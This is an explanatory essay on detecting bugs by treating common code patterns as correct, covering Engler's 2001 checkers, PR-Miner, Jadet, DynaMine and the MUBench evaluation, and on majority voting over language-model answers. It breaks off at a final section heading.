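# Frequency as a sign of correctness, in bug detection and in majority votes over AI outputs

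## How can a mistake be found without knowing the right answer?

Programmers and people who supervise AI have more output than they can check by hand, and often nobody has written down what correct output would look like. So they often use methods that assume that what is common is probably right. One family of bug detectors reads a large body of code, learns what that code usually does, and flags the places that do something else. In a majority vote over AI answers, the user asks a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text) the same question several times and keeps the most common answer.

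*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a "test oracle" as a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. A full written specification could serve as an oracle, but most testers in industry don't have one, and the specifications that do exist soon fall out of date. Without one, a person has to check the results one by one, relying on experience and general knowledge. Sometimes a person can't check them either, because people wrote the program to find an answer that nobody knew.

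In a big system, the rules that code must follow are hard to list. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, the 2001 Stanford paper by Engler, Chen and colleagues that set out the frequency method, calls this the biggest obstacle to finding bugs. Most of the rules inside Linux, one of the two operating systems they checked, had grown out of the uncoordinated work of hundreds or thousands of developers, who left millions of lines of code and almost no documentation. *How to find lots of bugs in real code*, a lecture by Engler, Chelf and colleagues from the same group, gives examples of what a checker would have to know, such as whether one function must follow another, whether a call can fail, and which lock protects which piece of data. There are hundreds or thousands of such questions.

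AI has made the volume of output a more pressing problem. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, was processing 275 million commits (saved changes) a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own systems, and that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems with limited human attention, including systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human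 oversight well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow, which is when researchers had expected trouble. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An open problem has no known answer to check against. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof that a computer can check line by line, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). A proof checker of this kind is a verifier, meaning a check of correctness that does not depend on how many sources agree. The other results had no such complete proof,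 so someone had to read them or find an indirect sign of whether they were right.

### Contradiction and commonness

Engler and colleagues use comparisons with human behavior to explain two signs of a mistake that someone can recognize without knowing the right answer. The first is contradiction. If two witnesses give conflicting accounts of an evening, a listener who doesn't know what happened can still tell that at least one account is false.

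Code can also contradict itself. One Linux driver, the software for a piece of communications hardware, checked whether its record of a card was missing. If it was, the driver printed an error message that included a number looked up in that same record. A reader doesn't need to know what the card is for to see that this cannot work. Another driver used a piece of data and only afterwards checked whether the data existed. If the data always exists, the check is pointless and the programmer should delete it. If it is sometimes absent, the earlier line can crash the system. The code alone doesn't show which is the case, but one of the two lines has to change either way.

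The second sign is how common a behavior is. If only one person does something, it may be right or it may be a coincidence. If thousands of people do the same thing and one does something different, the thousands are probably right and the one wrong.

The standard example in code is the lock. A modern program does many things at once, and a lock stops two of them from changing the same data at the same moment. One part of the program takes the lock, does its work and releases it. A part that never releases the lock can leave all the others waiting forever. A checking tool can spot a missing "unlock" without knowing what locks are for. If it finds one place where a call to "lock" comes before a call to "unlock", that could be chance. If it finds the same pair in 999 of 1,000 places across the system, chance is no longer a good explanation. Programmers evidently believe that the two calls belong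 together, so the one place without an "unlock" is worth checking.

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, though it may not show which of the two statements to correct. If every source makes the same mistake, there is no contradiction to find. Commonness singles out a particular item as a likely mistake, but it gives only a probability, and it needs many examples, since three establish very little. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay for teachers of testing, describes oracles in general as heuristics, useful aids to a decision that sometimes point to the wrong one, and this description fits commonness well.

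### Rules, patterns and exceptions

Most programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The functions that a library offers to other programs make up its API (application programming interface), and most APIs come with rules about how to call them. In Java, for example, one common kind of object provides the items in a collection one at a time. Its "next" function fetches the next item, and its "hasNext" function reports whether any items are left. A program that calls "next" when there are none stops with an error, so it must first make sure that an item is left.

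A usage pattern is a way of calling an API, or of combining operations, that recurs often in a body of code. *Detecting Object Usage Anomalies*, by Wasylkowski, Zeller and Lindig, describes one such pattern, in which code normally calls "hasNext" before calling "next". A deviation is a departure from the most common pattern or, for AI answers, from the most common answer. A misuse is a use of an API that breaks one of the API's actual rules, whether or not that use is rare.

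Patterns show what programmers usually do, and anyone with enough code can count them. Whether something is a misuse depends on what the library requires, which counting doesn't measure directly. For example, a programmer might add an item to an empty collection and ask for the first item on the next line, skipping the usual call to "hasNext". This departs from the pattern but isn't a misuse, because the collection cannot be empty at that point. Detectors that look for unusual code still treat patterns as correct and departures from them as mistakes. Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) call this assumption naive in *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*.

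One good reason to presume that common practice is right is that other people's code often records rules that the manual leaves out. In *Detecting Missing Method Calls As Violations of the Majority Rule*, Monperrus and Mezini (2013) give the example of Sandra, an invented developer whose troubles they assembled from real forum posts. Sandra is adding a dialog page to Eclipse, a program for writing software. She follows the documentation but gets an obscure error message, because the framework requires every such page to call the function "setControl" and the page's documentation never mentions it. She loses two hours and has to ask a mailing list. A tool that compared her page with other people's could have identified the missing call. Monperrus and Mezini based their tool on a principle from voting theory: if most similar pieces of code contain a call and one lacks it, the majority is presumed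 right.

### Many answers to one question

With a language model, the crowd can be many answers to the same question. A model writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this is why the same question can get different replies. Each reply is called a sample.

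Replies may still vary when users switch off the random choice so that the software always takes the most probable word. The computers that run these models process many people's requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which a computer adds up long lists of numbers. Because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can produce a slightly different total. These small differences are enough to change a word, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

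A majority vote uses this variation. *BT-APE* (2026) studies how to word instructions for a model that sorts software requirements into categories. It runs the model three times on each requirement and keeps the category that appears at least twice. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) has a model predict how a described voter would choose between two parties, and asks an odd number of times to avoid ties. Where many answers are possible, the winner may have less than half the votes. For example, if five samples of a sum are 42, 42, 17, 40 and 39, the vote returns 42. This is strictly a plurality, but it is usually called a majority vote. When all the samples come from one model, the procedure is also called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022).

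Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, summarizes the reasoning behind majority voting and then disputes it. The reasoning is that a model's answers will vary when it is unsure, so agreement among answers is evidence that they are correct, and the vote discards the others.

Engineers used votes of this kind long before language models. In N-version programming, as Barr and colleagues describe it, several versions of a program run side by side, and a vote decides which result to use when they differ. Two independently written versions are enough to reveal a fault, because if they produce different results from the same input, at least one of them is faulty, even if nobody knows the right result. The versions are supposed to come from separate teams, perhaps in different programming languages, whereas repeated samples from a single model have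 no such separation.

### The four cases

Being common and being correct are different properties, and they can combine in four ways. Clocks provide an everyday example of each.

Nearly all the clocks in a railway station show 9:15, which is the correct time, so their reading is common and right. One clock stopped in the night and shows 8:40, so its reading is rare and wrong. In a hotel lobby, five clocks show the local time and a sixth, labeled "Tokyo", is several hours off from the rest. Its reading is rare but right. In a house where nobody remembered that the clocks went back on Sunday, every clock is an hour fast, so their reading is common but wrong.

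The same four cases turn up in code and in the answers of a language model.

| Case | In code | Among several AI answers | Result of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and right | Programs release a lock after taking it | Most samples give the correct sum | Accepts it, correctly |
| Rare and wrong | One place never releases the lock | One sample contains a slip in arithmetic | Rejects it, correctly |
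| Rare but right | One function keeps the lock on purpose, because another function releases it later | One sample sees the catch in a trick question | Rejects it, mistakenly |
| Common but wrong | Many programmers have copied the same faulty example | Most samples fall for the trick | Accepts it, mistakenly |

Frequency methods handle the first two cases and fail on the last two. More careful counting would not help, because the counts can be identical. If one clock out of six shows a different time, the count is the same whether that clock has stopped or is set to Tokyo time, and someone has to read the sign to find out which.

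The two methods also differ in what people see when they fail. A bug detector reports exceptions to a programmer, so code that is rare but correct causes a false alarm, which the programmer can dismiss after a few minutes. A vote usually returns only the winning answer, so nobody sees a correct minority answer. When the most common version is wrong, the detector doesn't flag the many places that contain the mistake, and it may instead flag the code of a programmer who avoided it. The vote returns the wrong answer, and the high level of agreement makes that answer look well supported.

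An answer can therefore be rare but right for two different reasons. The Tokyo clock differs from the others in the lobby because it has another purpose, and they are right too. But suppose the house with the forgotten clocks also contains a phone that reset itself overnight. The phone differs because the other clocks are all wrong. A closer look at the lobby explains the Tokyo clock, but comparing the phone with the wall clocks shows only that they disagree. Somebody has to get the time from outside the house to find out which is right.

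## How does a bug detector learn rules from common usage?

The detector that Engler and colleagues described in 2001 starts with the general form of a rule and fills in the details by counting. A person writes a template such as "<a> must be paired with <b>", and the tool tries functions from the program in the two slots. Filling them with "lock" and "unlock" gives a rule that programs must follow. Most other pairs of functions give nonsense, and the tool uses the counts to separate the real rules from these.

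The tool reads the source code without running it and follows the possible paths through each function, a technique known as static analysis. This suits an operating system, because most of its code is drivers for hundreds of devices. A typical site has fewer than ten of those devices, so nobody could test all that code by running it.

### Beliefs and counts

Code contains evidence of what its programmer assumed. Engler and colleagues call these assumptions beliefs and divide them into two classes. A MUST belief is something the programmer has to believe for the code to make sense. For example, a programmer who divides by a number must believe that it isn't zero, and one who releases a lock must believe that the program is holding it. A contradiction between two MUST beliefs proves that the code contains a mistake.

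A MAY belief is one that the code suggests the programmer holds, although the pattern in the code could be a coincidence. If a function calls A and later calls B, the programmer may believe that B must always follow A, or may just have needed both in that function. A single example can't show which is true, so the tool has to collect many.

The detector treats every MAY belief as a MUST belief. It applies each candidate rule wherever the rule could apply, and records how many checks it made and how many failed. Engler and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small invented program that has one lock and two variables (named pieces of data), a and b. The detector must determine which of the variables, if either, the lock protects, meaning that code must hold the lock whenever it touches that variable. It starts with the assumption that the lock protects both.

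The program uses a four times and holds the lock for three of them, which makes four checks and one failure. It uses b three times and holds the lock for only one, which makes three checks and two failures. So the lock probably protects a, and the one use of a without it is worth inspecting. The single use of b under the lock is probably a coincidence, since using an unrelated variable while holding a lock does no harm.

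Engler and colleagues would usually discard b at this point, and they give this reason: "Programmers are usually right." They add that if this weren't true, there would be worse problems than a few bugs of this kind. The whole method depends on this assumption, which can also make the tool miss bugs. If the lock were supposed to protect b, both failures would be real mistakes, but the tool would discard them because there were too many.

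The same procedure works for other templates. Only the things to count change.

| Question in the template | What the tool checks | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Does lock L protect variable V? | Every use of V | The code holds L at the time |
| Must B follow A? | Every path that calls A | The path goes on to call B |
| Can function F fail? | Every use of F's result | The code first tests the result for failure |
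| Does security check Y protect operation X? | Every X | Y comes before it |

### The ranking formula

A large system yields an enormous number of candidate rules, most of them meaningless, and each can produce failures. Engler and colleagues sort the failures with a standard statistic for comparing proportions:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of checks, e is the number of successes, and p₀ is a benchmark success rate, usually 0.9. The numerator measures how far the observed share of successes is above or below 90%. The denominator is the standard error, the typical amount that share would vary by chance if each check independently had a 90% chance of success. The standard error shrinks as n grows, so the same share counts for more when it comes from more examples.

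The lock that code releases in 999 of 1,000 places has a success share of 0.999, which is 0.099 above the benchmark. The standard error is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.0095, and dividing 0.099 by it gives a z of about 10.4. Variable a in the invented program has three successes in four checks, a share of 0.75. That is 0.15 below the benchmark, and the standard error is also 0.15, so z is −1.0. For b, one success in three gives a z of about −3.3. The suspicious use of a therefore ranks above the two uses of b, but all three would rank far below the missing unlock in a real list.

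A plain percentage would be simpler, but it ignores the number of examples. *System-specific static bug finding*, a talk from about 2006 by Engler, Chou and colleagues, compares a rule that has one success and no failures with a rule that has 990 successes and 10 failures. The first rule ranks higher by percentage, at 100% against 99%, but the formula gives it a z of only 0.3, against 9.5 for the second.

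The value of z gives an order in which to read the reports, but it is not the probability that a particular piece of code is wrong. The benchmark of 0.9 is a choice, and the coin-toss model assumes that each programmer decided independently what to write, which is untrue of copied code. A rule that nobody breaks can have a very high z but is no use for finding bugs, because it produces no reports.

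Engler and colleagues also find opposite rules by using failures in place of successes in the formula. If programmers almost never check a function's result for failure, the function probably can't fail, and the few who do check may have misunderstood what it does.

Some MAY beliefs can be inferred without counting. At one point the invented program takes the lock, uses only `a`, and releases the lock. Since a lock has to protect something, either taking it there was pointless or the programmer believes it protects `a`. The unguarded use of `a` is therefore more likely to be a bug than its modest score of −1.0 suggests.

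### Why there is no cut-off

In their first version, Engler and colleagues chose a threshold for z, accepted every rule above it as true, checked the code against those rules, and put all the resulting errors into one pile. In the talk they call this approach a "HUGE mistake". The results depended heavily on the threshold. If it was too low, false alarms swamped them, and if it was too high, they found nothing of interest.

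Engler and colleagues then stopped deciding which rules were true and ranked the error reports instead. A person starts at the top of the list, where the evidence for the rule is strongest, and reads down until false alarms become too frequent to be worth the time, so nobody has to choose a cut-off in advance. A dubious rule does little harm because its reports are near the bottom. They report that the change made a notable difference.

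For paired calls, the tool also ranks reports by comparing the paths inside each function. This second ranking helps with code that is rare but correct, such as a function that takes a lock for another function to release. If a function releases the lock on most paths but not on one, its programmer evidently knew about the rule, so the tool ranks the report higher. If the function never releases the lock, the tool ranks the report lower.

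The tool also used function names to supplement its counts. To find functions that free memory, it considered only those with suggestive names, such as ones containing "free" or "dealloc". To find paired calls, it collected about 130,000 distinct sequences of related calls from Linux, then gave extra weight to names containing words such as "lock" and "release". Programmers choose such names to tell one another what a function is for, so the names provide evidence of intention that frequency alone doesn't.

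### What the 2001 checkers found

Engler and colleagues tried their checkers on versions of Linux and on OpenBSD, another operating system. The table separates the checkers that look for contradictions from those that count how often code follows a pattern. The first few rows mention pointers, which are values that record where in memory a piece of data is. A null pointer doesn't point to any data, and using one can crash the system.

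| Checker | System | Errors | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | | | |
| Code finds that a pointer is null, then uses it | Linux | 79 | 26 |
| Code uses a pointer, then tests whether it is null | Linux | 102 | 4 |
| Code tests a pointer whose state it already knows | Linux | 24 | 10 |
| Code treats the same pointer as both safe and dangerous | Linux and OpenBSD | 30 | 19 |
| Code uses the wrong kind of test for failure | Linux | 5 | 6 |
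| **Counting** | | | |
| Code doesn't test for a failure that others test for | Linux | 154 | 16 |
| The same | OpenBSD | 41 | 21 |
| Code uses memory after handing it back | Linux | 23 | 11 |
| Code leaves out the second of two paired calls | Linux | 23 | 11 |

The checker for dangerous pointers also found five errors in an older version of Linux, for which there is no count of false positives.

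In both groups, roughly four reports in five were real errors. A contradiction is supposed to prove an error, and that logic was sound, but the contradiction checkers still raised false alarms because the tool sometimes misread the code. Most of the false alarms about null pointers came from macros, which are abbreviations that the computer expands into longer code. A macro may contain a test that makes sense in general but is unnecessary where a programmer has used it.

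For the counting checkers, the figure depends on how far down the list the researchers read. They started with the most promising reports and stopped when the quality fell, so the figure describes the top of the list and would have been lower had they read to the end. It also leaves out the errors that the tools missed, which nobody counted. But the test was hard in some respects, because the researchers had already checked earlier versions of both systems and reported what they found, and developers had fixed many of the easy cases. As outsiders, the researchers could have mistaken correct code for a bug, but they sent almost everything to the developers, who corrected many of the errors immediately.

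The paper gives identical results for the checkers in the last two rows: 23 errors, 14 of which the team's earlier tools could not find, and 11 false positives. The match could be chance or a copying mistake. The later talk repeats the 23 errors and 11 false positives for the memory checker.

The best evidence for learning rules by counting comes from the 154 missing tests in Linux. Of these, 52 involved functions the team already knew could fail. The team had not known about the functions in the other 102, so a checker using the team's own list would have missed them. Engler and colleagues say their tools recovered every rule the team had previously written by hand, and found ten to a hundred times as many more.

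Counting also led Engler and colleagues, through a false alarm, to a kind of bug none of them had imagined. When one Linux function fails, it returns an error number encoded as a memory address instead of a null pointer, and callers have to detect it with a special test. The tool flagged a caller that used this test correctly, because it was checking for the ordinary null test. It would check for the null test only if some other caller had used it, so the researchers searched for that caller and found the real bug. If the function failed there, the system would treat the error number as a valid address and overwrite whatever was stored at it. The researchers, who had examined more than a thousand errors by hand, rank this one among the worst.

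### Rules without templates

A template can only produce rules of a form that somebody has already thought of, and most later detectors don't use templates. *Guided Pattern Mining for API Misuse Detection by Change-Based Code Analysis* (Nielebock, Heumüller and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure these detectors share: collect code, convert it into a form a computer can compare, search for frequent patterns, rank the patterns, and report code that departs from the highest-ranked ones. The detectors differ mainly in what they count and how common a pattern has to be.

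*PR-Miner* (Li and Zhou, 2005) borrows a technique that shops use to find which products customers buy together. It treats each function in a program as a shopping basket containing the other functions it calls and the variables and data types it uses. A combination that appears in at least 15 functions counts as a pattern, and the number of functions it appears in is its support. From each pattern, PR-Miner derives rules under which a function that contains one part of the pattern should also contain the rest. A rule's confidence is the share of functions containing that part that also contain the rest, and PR-Miner discards any rule with a confidence below 90%.

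For example, Linux code that sets up a certain kind of storage device should create a record for the device, register it and then scan it. Li and Zhou found 29 functions that did the first two steps, and 27 of them (93%) also did the third. With confidence in the rule that high, PR-Miner flagged the two functions that left out the scan, and Li and Zhou reported them to the Linux developers as bugs. Another possible rule from the same pattern was that any function that registers a device should also create the record and scan it. Only 27 of the 37 functions that registered a device (73%) did both, so PR-Miner dropped that rule.

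Another rule had much stronger support. In 480 places, functions that changed two particular fields in a record of network data also released the record's memory. One function, "skb_clone", changed the fields without releasing the memory, so the rule's confidence was 480 out of 481, or 99.8%. But the function was correct, because its job is to make a copy that other code will use and release later. The 2001 formula gives this false alarm a z of about 7.2, while the two missing scans score only about 0.6. A high score is good evidence that a rule exists, but it doesn't settle whether a particular exception is a mistake.

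PR-Miner extracted 32,283 rules from Linux in less than a minute. Only about 14% involved just two elements, as a template for pairs requires. Li and Zhou read the 60 highest-ranked reports and found 16 bugs, 24 false alarms, and 20 cases of correct code where the report still documented something useful, such as the need to release memory later. In the database program PostgreSQL, the top 60 reports included 6 bugs and 45 false alarms. Like the Stanford group, Li and Zhou had to assume that most existing code is right, specifically that the program has already been reasonably tested and works most of the time.

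### Order, paths and structure

PR-Miner treats each function as an unordered set of calls, so it misses bugs where a function makes the right calls in the wrong order. It also misses bugs where a function omits calls on one path but makes them on another, since one correct path is enough to put every call in the set.

*FaultMiner* (Gopalakrishna, Spafford and Vitek, 2006) counts sequences of events along each path through a program. In the remote-login program OpenSSH, for example, a call that starts a data packet comes before the call that sends it in 39 sequences. The user sets a minimum support and two confidence thresholds, one high and one low. The high threshold is used to find omissions. If call B follows call A on 99 paths and is missing on one, somebody may have forgotten it. Additions are found with the low threshold. If B follows A on 1,000 paths and a call to C comes between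 them on only ten, the call to C may be the mistake. Tests on four widely used programs found two new potential vulnerabilities and four known bugs.

Jadet (2007), a Java tool by Wasylkowski and colleagues, records which calls can come before which others on the same object. In an ordinary loop over a collection, "hasNext" can come before "next", and "next" can come before another "hasNext". Jadet collects these facts for every method (a function defined in a class) and looks for patterns, which are sets of facts that recur across methods. It reports a method that deviates from a pattern only if more than 20 methods follow the pattern, the confidence is above 90%, and the deviating method lacks at most two of the pattern's facts. Wasylkowski and colleagues chose these values after trying a few alternatives, without a systematic search.

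Jadet ranks the remaining reports by dividing the number of methods that follow a pattern by the number that violate it in the same way, then multiplying the result by a uniqueness factor. This factor lowers the score of reports about classes that produce many other reports, because some classes let programmers choose freely among several functions, and a less common choice among them is not a sign of a mistake.

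The two highest-ranked reports for AspectJ, a large Java programming tool, had nearly the same score, but only one was a real defect. In both, a loop that looked as if it should go through a whole collection stopped after the first item. In the first case, 697 methods followed the usual pattern and one did not, for a score of 174.25. This was the defect, because the loop should have processed every item. In the second, 696 methods followed the pattern and one did not, for a score of 174.00. That code worked correctly because its collection could never hold more than one item, though a loop was an odd way to write it. A programmer could not tell the cases apart from the scores and had to know what was in the two collections.

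The results got much worse further down the list. Wasylkowski and colleagues checked by hand all 790 violations that Jadet reported in AspectJ. They found 2 defects, 5 "code smells" (signs that something may go wrong), and 84 places where the code could be easier to read or maintain. Another 694 were false alarms, and they could not classify the remaining 5. Both defects were among the ten highest-ranked groups of reports, so the ranking greatly reduced the reading needed to find them.

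GrouMiner (2009) records more of the code's structure by representing each use of an API as a graph. The nodes are calls, data accesses and control structures such as conditions and loops, and the links show how they depend on each other. GrouMiner then searches for smaller graphs that recur and reports uses that lack one of their nodes. As *Investigating next steps in static API misuse detection* (2019) explains, this lets it detect a missing condition or loop as well as a missing call.

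Monperrus and Mezini's 2013 majority-rule detector looks only for missing calls and needs no input except the source code. *Machine learning of bug pattern detection rules* (2018) compares three variants of the technique on more than 600 Android apps.

### Counting past changes and other people's code

All these methods need plenty of examples, and a single program may not have enough. *NEGWeb* (Thummalapenta and Xie, 2007) addresses this by extending the search to billions of lines of open-source code to learn which conditions programmers normally test around an API call.

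A bug detector can also learn rules from a program's own history. *DynaMine* (Livshits and Zimmermann, 2005) examines check-ins, the sets of changes that programmers save to a shared record of a project. If programmers often add calls to two functions in the same check-in, the functions may belong together. *DynaMine* considers pairs that were added together at least four times. It ignores functions with more than 100 additions, because these turn up alongside almost everything.

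Change history also contains evidence of mistakes, because very small changes are often repairs. DynaMine therefore gives priority to patterns that include a call someone once added in a one-line change. This worked much better than ranking by confidence alone. The 24 pairs from the repair-based ranking led to 222 places in the code with violations, while the 28 pairs from the confidence ranking led to 32.

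DynaMine then runs the program and counts how often it follows each pattern (v) and how often it breaks it. The limit for violations is v/10 or 100, whichever is smaller. Suppose the program follows a pattern 50 times. DynaMine classes the pattern as a likely usage pattern if there are fewer than 5 violations, as a likely error pattern (a real rule that programmers often break) if there are 5 to 100, and as unlikely if there are more than 100. It also classes a pattern as unlikely if the program follows it no more than five times. Livshits and Zimmermann chose these limits to match their intuition.

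The upper limit lets a pattern survive even when the program breaks it twice as often as it follows it. In the text editor jEdit, the calls "start" and "stop" matched 83 times and failed to match 98 times, yet DynaMine still classed the pair as a likely error pattern. A simple majority vote over the program's behavior would have rejected it. DynaMine also used the record of past changes, which had already suggested that the two calls belonged together.

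With such limits, a detector can also learn a false rule. Two other calls in jEdit respond to a user adding text and removing text, respectively. They matched 17 times and failed to match 11 times, so they also qualified as a likely error pattern, although a user who adds text need not later remove it. In total, Livshits and Zimmermann selected 56 patterns from jEdit and the larger program Eclipse. Of these, 32 occurred while the programs were running, and 21 qualified as likely usage or error patterns. The tool found 263 violations, which the researchers describe as likely bugs that still need careful study.

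### From research to customers

In a talk by Coverity's founders, Engler and colleagues name statistical inference as an example of a technique that is hard to deploy commercially, although the company had more than 100 customers by then. The people who use a tool are not the people who built it, and in their slides, Engler and colleagues describe them as "Naïve. Inattentive. Cruel." They also say that the company's checkers lagged well behind their research checkers in some ways.

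Other parts of the talk suggest why. The founders wanted reports to be both true and easy to diagnose, and they preferred not to report errors that were too hard to explain. Customers disputed even simple reports. One insisted that the language standard allowed a program to write just past the end of a list, and another insisted that the symbol for "and" meant "or". A contradiction is easier to explain because the programmer can look at the two lines that conflict, and the founders call their checker for contradictory beliefs about null pointers "trivial, amazingly effective". A statistical report shows only that hundreds of other places do something different, so the programmer still has to work out whether this place has a reason to be an exception.

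The number of reports was a problem in itself. The founders observe that a customer who receives ten bug reports will fix all ten, but one who receives 10,000 will not, and that users really want the five or ten that matter most. Frequency can't identify those, because the rarity of a piece of code is unrelated to how much harm the code could do. Nearly two decades after the 2001 paper, Nielebock and colleagues wrote that detectors based on usage patterns had still not been adopted in practice. They blamed this partly on false alarms and partly on the lack of a good way to choose which code a detector should learn from.

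## How often is unusual code actually wrong?

For a long time nobody could compare the detectors' false alarms, because each team tested its own tool on programs it chose itself. Amann and colleagues surveyed twelve detectors and found that published precision, the share of reported findings that are real mistakes, ranged from 5% to 90%. Nobody had measured recall, the share of real mistakes that a detector reports. The researchers therefore ran four detectors on the same programs and checked the findings by hand.

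### Four detectors on the same code

Measuring recall requires a list of known mistakes. Amann and colleagues had built one, called MUBench, by reading more than 1,200 bug reports and surveying developers. It held 90 misuses of Java APIs, and they wrote another 10 by hand. For each misuse from a real project, MUBench includes the faulty version of the program and the change that fixed it. They could compile only 29 of the 55 program versions, which left 64 misuses for the experiments.

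The first experiment measured the precision of four detectors: Jadet, its successor Tikanga, GrouMiner, and DMMC, Monperrus and Mezini's majority-rule detector. Each detector learned patterns from five projects separately, and two researchers independently read up to 20 of its top findings per project. They marked generously, accepting a report of a missing call to "hasNext" even when the real fault was that the program never tested the result of that call. Of the 230 findings they read, 17 (7.4%) were real misuses.

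The other two experiments measured recall. In one, the researchers gave each detector 50 copies of the corrected code for each of the 64 misuses, so that it always had the right pattern to learn from. In the other, which was closer to normal use, each detector had only the project to learn from. The detectors had to find 53 misuses, 39 from MUBench and 14 that detectors had found in the first of the three experiments.

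| Detector | Findings read | Real misuses | Precision | Recall with correct examples supplied | Recall in realistic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tikanga | 44 | 5 | 11.4% | 20.3% | 13.2% |
| Jadet | 39 | 4 | 10.3% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| DMMC | 81 | 8 | 9.9% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| GrouMiner | 66 | 0 | 0% | 48.4% | 0% |

Even the realistic recall figures overstate the detectors' performance. DMMC found two of the 39 misuses originally in MUBench, and the other three detectors found none. All the remaining hits were misuses that one of the four had already reported in the first experiment. The 14 misuses from that experiment were all of one kind, a missing check before the program takes an item from a collection.

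GrouMiner did best when it had correct examples and found nothing without them. Bias against the tool is unlikely, since two of the researchers had helped to create it. Amann and colleagues suspect that a single project often contains too few correct uses of an API for a detector to learn the pattern.

### Why correct code looked wrong

Amann and colleagues also identified the cause of each of the 213 false alarms. In some cases, the tools misread the code. Other false alarms would occur even if a tool read code perfectly, because the code was unusual but correct. The researchers don't divide the causes into these two groups, and two causes fall between them.

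| Cause of the false alarm | Number | Share | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use is uncommon but legal | 73 | 34.3% | Frequency |
| The tool misread the code | 51 | 23.9% | Tool |
| The code follows a correct alternative | 41 | 19.2% | Frequency |
| A class uses its own functions, or spreads one use over several functions | 26 | 12.2% | Both |
| A check on one object also covers another | 14 | 6.6% | Both |
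| The detector has a bug | 5 | 2.3% | Tool |
| The program may make the call any number of times | 3 | 1.4% | Frequency |

A typical example of uncommon but legal code involves a Java "map", which stores pairs such as a name and a phone number. Programs that read such a pair usually call both "getKey" and "getValue". DMMC and Jadet learned this pattern and flagged code that needed only one of the two calls. Jadet also flagged code that made them in the other order. The library allows either call alone, or both in any order. The detectors raised 42 false alarms of this sort, about functions that only fetch a value. They raised five more about code that added a single item to a collection without a loop, because programs usually add items inside one.

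Some false alarms involved code that called "next" without first calling "hasNext". In 16 cases, the code checked whether the collection was empty, or how many items it held, before taking the first item, which is just as safe. A detector can learn to accept several patterns for the same job. Alattin, another detector in the survey, accepted less frequent alternatives as well as the main pattern, and this cut false alarms by 28% on average in its developers' own tests. But it also made Alattin miss some misuses that occurred several times, because a repeated mistake looks the same as a correct but uncommon practice.

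Misreadings are a more ordinary engineering problem, and better program analysis would remove many of them. In 17 cases the detectors failed to track calls inside nested conditions, and in five they failed to recognize that two names referred to the same object. In others, the supposedly missing call was in a helper function that the detector didn't analyze.

One false alarm, in Google's Closure compiler for JavaScript, had both causes. The compiler's NeighborIterator class goes through two lists, and its "next" function can take an item from the second list without checking that any are left. The code is correct because any program using the class has to call its "hasNext" function first, which checks both lists. Analyzing the whole class might have revealed this, but the detector had also applied a pattern for code that uses an iterator to code that implements one.

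In 14 reports, one check covers two objects. Typically, the program keeps two lists of equal length, checks the size of one and then reads from the other. Amann and colleagues call this dangerous because a later change could make the lengths differ, and they say a warning might be justified. They still counted these reports as false alarms because the code works as it stands.

Frequency alone accounts for 117 of the 213 false alarms (55%), and the tools alone account for 56 (26%). If perfect program analysis had removed those 56 and nothing had replaced them, precision would have risen only from 7.4% to 9.8%.

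### Why rare mistakes are hard to pick out

Precision can be low even when misuses are much more likely than correct uses to be rare. In an invented set of 1,000 uses of an API, ten are misuses, and all ten are rare. Of the 990 correct uses, 80 are also rare. A detector that flags every rare use reports 90 uses, of which 10 are misuses, so its precision is 11%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

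P(wrong | rare) = P(rare | wrong) × P(wrong) / [P(rare | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(rare | right) × P(right)]

Here P(wrong) is 0.01, because 10 of the 1,000 uses are wrong, and P(right) is 0.99. P(rare | wrong), the chance that a misuse is rare, is 1. P(rare | right), the chance that a correct use is rare, is 80/990, or about 0.081. The formula gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.08), or about 0.11.

Rarity is therefore evidence of a mistake, since it raises the chance of one from 1% to 11%. But correct uses outnumber misuses by 99 to 1, so although only a small share of correct uses are rare, those still outnumber the misuses by eight to one. Scanning ten times as much code of the same kind wouldn't raise precision, because 100 of the 900 flagged uses would be misuses. The detector needs some other way to rule out legal uses. If it could rule out half of the original 80, precision would rise to 20%. To reach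 50%, it would have to rule out 70 of them.

The formula may also explain why some published scores were so much higher. One detector in the survey looked only for missing error handling in C programs, and its developers confirmed 90% of its 292 findings. If nearly all correct code handles a certain error, few correct uses are rare, so an exception is much more suspicious. This probably helped the 2001 Stanford checkers too, since people had written their templates around such rules. Amann and colleagues noticed that specialized detectors seemed more precise, but warned that the tests were too different to compare. The choice of test can matter a great deal. In its developers' first evaluation, 74% of DMMC's 19 findings were real, compared with 9.9% here.

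### What improved the results

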